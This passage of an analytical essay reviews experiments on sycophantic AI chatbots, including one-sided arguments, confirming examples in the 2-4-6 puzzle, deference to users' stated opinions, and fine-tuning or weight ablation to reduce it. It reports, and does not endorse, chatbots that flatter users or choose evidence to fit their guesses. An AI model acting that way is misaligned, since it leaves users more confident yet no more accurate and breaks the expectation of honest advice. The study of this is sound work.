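The likely explanation is that a person who leans one way has usually overlooked something on the other side. She may therefore have learned more from the 38% of arguments that opposed her leaning than from the 62% that supported it. For example, one participant who was inclined to put little into a shared fund learned from the ordinary chatbot that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the giver but would benefit the group as a whole, and put in $1.61 out of $3. Another with the same inclination talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed trusting one's own instincts, and put in nothing. These are only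 two conversations, but across tasks, too, the chatbot brought people together less when more of its arguments supported their leanings. Its share of supporting arguments predicted the effect better than its flattery did.

The chatbot also didn't narrow the gap just by confusing people, since their answers became more accurate.

### What the gap says about conformity

If the principal gives the advice weight w, a conforming advisor closes a share w(1 − λ) of the distance between her guess and the truth. Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, which was the same whichever way a participant leaned. In those tasks, perfect advice that everyone followed would have closed the gap completely. The ordinary chatbot closed about a quarter of it (0.18 out of 0.73), but this estimate is rough.

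This result could mean, for example, that participants gave a weight of 25% to a chatbot that didn't conform at all, or a weight of 50% to one with λ = 0.5. The chatbot may also have failed to work out the right answer in three minutes. In the purchasing example, if w is 0.25 and λ is 0, there is no conformity to remove. If both are 0.5, the head's average loss is 14.1, but it would be 7.25 if she gave the same weight to the advisor who adds 2. She would do better with the biased advisor as long as his bias was below about 5.6.

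The difference between the two chatbots is easier to interpret. The share of the distance closed was about 85% lower with the more sycophantic chatbot. If participants gave both chatbots the same weight, 1 − λ fell by the same proportion, so if the ordinary chatbot had λ = 0.2, the more sycophantic one had λ = 0.88. Sampling error is large enough that the true reduction could be only about half, but the estimate suggests that a one-sentence instruction can change λ a great deal. Counting arguments would have understated the change, because the share of opposing arguments fell only from 38% to 23%.

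The instruction to be agreeable also made GPT-5.2 lose more of its usefulness as an advisor than GPT-4o did. With GPT-5.2, a narrowing of 0.26 became a slight widening of 0.05, while with GPT-4o the narrowing fell only from 0.17 to 0.12. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2, the newer model, was if anything the more useful advisor.

The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their choices, but it did no more for their accuracy than the ordinary one, and possibly less. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, it also made them more confident that the best choice lay on the side they had first leaned toward. Someone who leaves a conversation more certain will probably give less weight to the next advisor who disagrees with her.

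### Whether the people who needed correcting got it

Conformity is most harmful when the principal is badly wrong, but the experiment's main results don't separate participants whose leaning was wrong from those whose leaning was right. The nearest comparison is based on whether participants understood the task at first. In the 9% of cases where they made a mistake on one of two comprehension questions, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.36, compared with 0.19 in the other cases. This suggests that the chatbot helped more when participants knew less. However, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and a participant who misread the instructions may still have leaned the right way.

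Participants also stated only a direction, not a number, so the size of their error before the conversation is unknown. Estimating G would require a first guess on the same scale as the final choice.

Because the control group had no advisor, the experiment compares a mildly conforming advisor with none. The formulas also imply that such an advisor should help. The experiment was not designed to test whether people would have done still better with a biased advisor who didn't conform.

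### Whether users want more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants to rate the chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were slightly less likely to want the same chatbot again. A developer who trained on these ratings would have had no reason to make the chatbot more agreeable than the ordinary version.

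That ordinary level already favours the user, and the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer a less sycophantic chatbot. By contrast, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. The two findings are compatible if people like some agreement but tire of too much.

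Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the standard opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. They found no clear increase in one-sidedness since 2024, so by this measure, competition for users had not yet steadily raised λ.

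### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Batista and Griffiths, reports an experiment in which agreement did much more damage. The experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. People tend to guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

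The 557 participants worked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In each round they saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The chatbot chose the later examples, which were all supposed to satisfy the real rule, and its method of choosing them varied by group.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
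|---|---|---|
| From a random list, whatever the user guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. Participants who saw random examples became far less sure of themselves and found the rule five times as often, though about 70% of them still never found it.

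A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise the user's thinking but not told how to choose examples. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise did no visible harm beyond what the unmodified chatbot did. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that flattery matters less than which arguments the user hears.

### Why a rational user is misled

Batista and Griffiths show that even an unbiased user can become overconfident if she assumes that a chatbot picks examples at random when it actually picks them to fit her guess.

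A simplified version of the puzzle uses only rising sequences of three whole numbers from 1 to 20. Of these, 120 contain only even numbers, and 8 of those 120 go up by two. Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, the user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two." She proposes the second rule, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12.

If she thinks the example is random, she treats it as strong evidence for the narrow rule, because she would have a 1 in 8 chance of seeing it under that rule and only a 1 in 120 chance under the broad rule. The odds rise to 15 to 1, so her confidence in the narrow rule goes from 50% to 94%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99.6%. But the chatbot would have shown her an example like this whichever rule was true, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%.

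A random example would have helped much more. If the broad rule is true, 14 out of 15 random examples break the narrow rule, so she would usually have found her mistake at once.

Confidence in the narrow rule rises for each user who proposes it, but the average across all users does not change. Suppose half of the users propose each rule, and the chatbot gives everyone a random example that fits the rule they proposed. Those who proposed the narrow rule then give it a probability of 94%, while those who proposed the broad rule give the narrow one about 6% on average. The overall average is still 50%, so users are more confident and more divided, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general for users whose probability of proposing a rule equals the probability they assign to it.

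The mechanism bears on the break-even condition mainly through how the principal uses the advice. A head who treats advice that repeats her own guess as independent evidence counts that guess twice, as she did earlier when she gave a conforming report only part of the weight.

### How much the puzzle proves

The puzzle makes conformity look especially harmful because it is designed to make the first guess wrong. In the stock example, this is like looking only at seasons when demand is far from the head's guess. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the user's leaning was reasonable.

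The two experiments also use different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with one that ignored the user's guess. A moderately conforming advisor can be better than no advisor and still much worse than an independent one. Everyone in the puzzle experiment used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better alone.

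The chatbots also gave different kinds of help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the arguments opposed the user's leaning. In the puzzle, a user who heard only examples that fit her guess had nothing to correct it with.

Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. The unmodified chatbot did worse than the contradicting one by 8 percentage points, which was barely significant in a one-sided test. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not significant. Dropout rates also differed, with 16% of the random group never giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. But the gap of nearly 24 points between random examples and the unmodified chatbot is much too large to be due to chance.

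Random examples worked better than deliberate contradiction, possibly because an example chosen to break one guess can leave a similar guess intact. The chatbot might answer "goes up by two" with 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still suggests even numbers that go up by equal steps. An advisor who always opposes the principal and one who flatters her both base their advice on her guess. In this experiment, both were less useful than an advisor who ignored it.

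### When deference cancels another error

An AI model's tendency to shift toward a user's opinion can also improve its answers if the model was already erring in the opposite direction. Atwell and colleagues tested this by checking each model's answers against its own stated probabilities.

Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 50%, then receives evidence that, by its own estimate, is twice as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, its new answer should be 67%. An answer of 75% would be an over-update, and 55% would be an under-update. Now suppose the user adds that she expects the outcome, and this raises the model's answer by 0.4 in log-odds, the size of the total shift that Atwell and colleagues measured in GPT-4o-mini. The over-updated answer rises from 75% to 82%, which increases its error from 8 points to 15. The under-updated answer rises from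 55% to 65%, which reduces its error from 12 points to 2.

The table gives the change in the typical (root mean square) error, in percentage points, when the user states her opinion. The first two columns cover only cases where the model moved toward that opinion.

| Model | When it had over-updated | When it had under-updated | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +10 | −10 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3 | −9 | 0 |
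| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | +21 | −9 | +4 |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | +8 | −36 | −3 |

The increases in the first column are partly arithmetic. If an answer is already too high and the user's opinion raises it further, the error has to grow. The final column is more informative because it could have shown either an increase or a decrease. The overall changes are small, and only Llama's is statistically significant.

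The improvements resemble the case of the pessimistic head with the over-optimistic advisor, whose errors partly cancelled. An average close to zero can hide large effects in both directions, so it is little reassurance to a user whose model over-updates.

The design may also make sycophancy look less harmful than it is. In the forecasting task, Atwell and colleagues used evidence that was meant to make an outcome more likely, and the user in the prompt then predicted that same outcome. If a model had underused the evidence, the user's prediction therefore moved it in the right direction. If the user had predicted the opposite, it would have moved the model in the wrong direction. The task also measures consistency rather than truth, since a model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly from a bad starting point. The results are therefore better evidence about λ than about the principal's actual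 loss.

### When less sycophancy means more deference to others

Atwell and colleagues also tried to train sycophancy away. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers it had given that came closest to Bayes' rule. They reported both the total shift toward the user's opinion and the extra shift when the user rather than a third party made the prediction.

The fall in the extra shift, from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds, overstates the improvement, because the total effect of hearing the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The trained model had also begun to defer to third parties, which narrowed the difference between its responses to them and to the user. When the researchers asked for each probability five times instead of once, the total effect rose after training, from 0.51 to 0.77.

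A second method, which showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded the more consistent one, worked better. It reduced the total effect from 1.16 to 0.70 with single answers and from 0.51 to 0.34 with repeated ones. The total movement away from a correct answer is what matters to the principal, even if the model would have moved as far for someone else. A developer who tracked only the extra shift could therefore report a large improvement when users would notice a much smaller one, or none.

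### Models that ignore good advice too

The opposite problem is that a model may become less sycophantic by becoming more stubborn. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy as in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in the conversation. They asked whether models that resist users also resist people who know better.

Academic researchers gave models difficult multiple-choice questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from a source described as reliable, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The model's original answer was right and the suggestion wrong in half of the questions, and the reverse was true in the rest. This design separates cases where deferring introduces an error from cases where it corrects one, which a simple sycophancy score does not do.

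Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test that used only users' suggestions would leave out this second difference and make Opus 5 seem a much better advisor than Sonnet 5.

Which model gives better answers depends on how often the users or sources that contradict it are right. The table shows the net change in correct answers, assuming that users who contradict a model are right one time in ten and reliable sources that contradict it are right nine times in ten. The calculation also assumes that the model adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often, and that its own answer is right whenever the suggestion is wrong.

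| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contradictions from users | −17 | −62 |
| 100 contradictions from reliable sources | +22 | +78 |
| 100 of each | +5 | +16 |
| 200 from users and 100 from sources | −12 | −46 |

Sonnet 5 does better if users and reliable sources contradict the model equally often, and Opus 5 does better if users do so twice as often as reliable sources. Neither model distinguishes well between the two. Each follows users and reliable sources at fairly similar rates, whereas an ideal advisor would nearly always follow the source and rarely follow the user.

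The experiment concerns the difference between λ and the warranted weight. Shapira and colleagues found that models take account of how good the evidence seems. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. But the models also gave a user's unsupported claim somewhat more weight than the same claim from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify as a response to evidence.

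Simple remedies reduced deference to both users and reliable sources. When the researchers told models not to be sycophantic toward the user, the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources, though the instruction didn't mention sources. Across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

The link may lie partly in how the models work internally. Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to sycophancy in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Setting 1,000 of these weights to zero in each model, out of several billion, reduced sycophancy and barely changed scores on general tests. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, including corrections that would have fixed a mistake.

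They then searched again, using only examples of deference to reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights they found were the same as those found for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples produced an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to rely on only partly the same weights. Training might therefore be able to reduce one without the other, although larger models may be organized differently.

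For a developer, the connection increases the downside of lowering λ. If an AI advisor never gives way to the principal, she benefits when she is wrong but loses when she has information the advisor lacks. The baseline in the stock example has no such loss because it assumes the advisor knows the state exactly.

### The missing comparison with a biased advisor

None of these experiments includes an advisor with a commercial bias, so they can't show whether conformity is worse than such a bias. No published experiment seems to give people the same decisions with a commercially biased AI advisor and with a conforming one. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research on AI systems built to persuade people, and on investment advice from AI that is biased or unrepresentative, but no direct comparison between such advice and sycophantic advice.

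The researchers could extend their design by adding a third chatbot to the task where people divide money between savings and a stock fund. This chatbot would recommend the fund to everyone, as if it earned a commission. A task with a correct answer would be better for measuring the loss, because nobody can say for certain how much risk a particular investor should take. Participants would also have to give a numerical first guess, so that the researchers could see how each chatbot performed when the guess was close and when it was far off.

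Such an experiment needn't be very large. With the numbers from the stock example and λ = 0.5, the conforming advisor's loss averages 6.25, with a standard deviation of 8.8 across decisions, while the biased advisor's loss is always 4. If people followed the advice exactly, about 120 decisions with the conforming advisor would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Real participants would follow it less exactly, and they might notice that one chatbot always recommends the same thing and start to discount its advice. The experiment would also have to measure this discounting, since a bias that people can see and correct does them less harm.

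Comparing two ready-made advisors would still not capture the exchange the head makes when she offers her bonus. To study that, researchers would have to start with a biased model, train it on users' approval, and measure both its bias and its conformity before and after. If users recognized the bias and gave biased answers lower ratings, the result might be close to full replacement. If they rewarded only agreement with their own guesses, it would probably be closer to partial replacement, in which conformity stops being worthwhile at a much lower λ.
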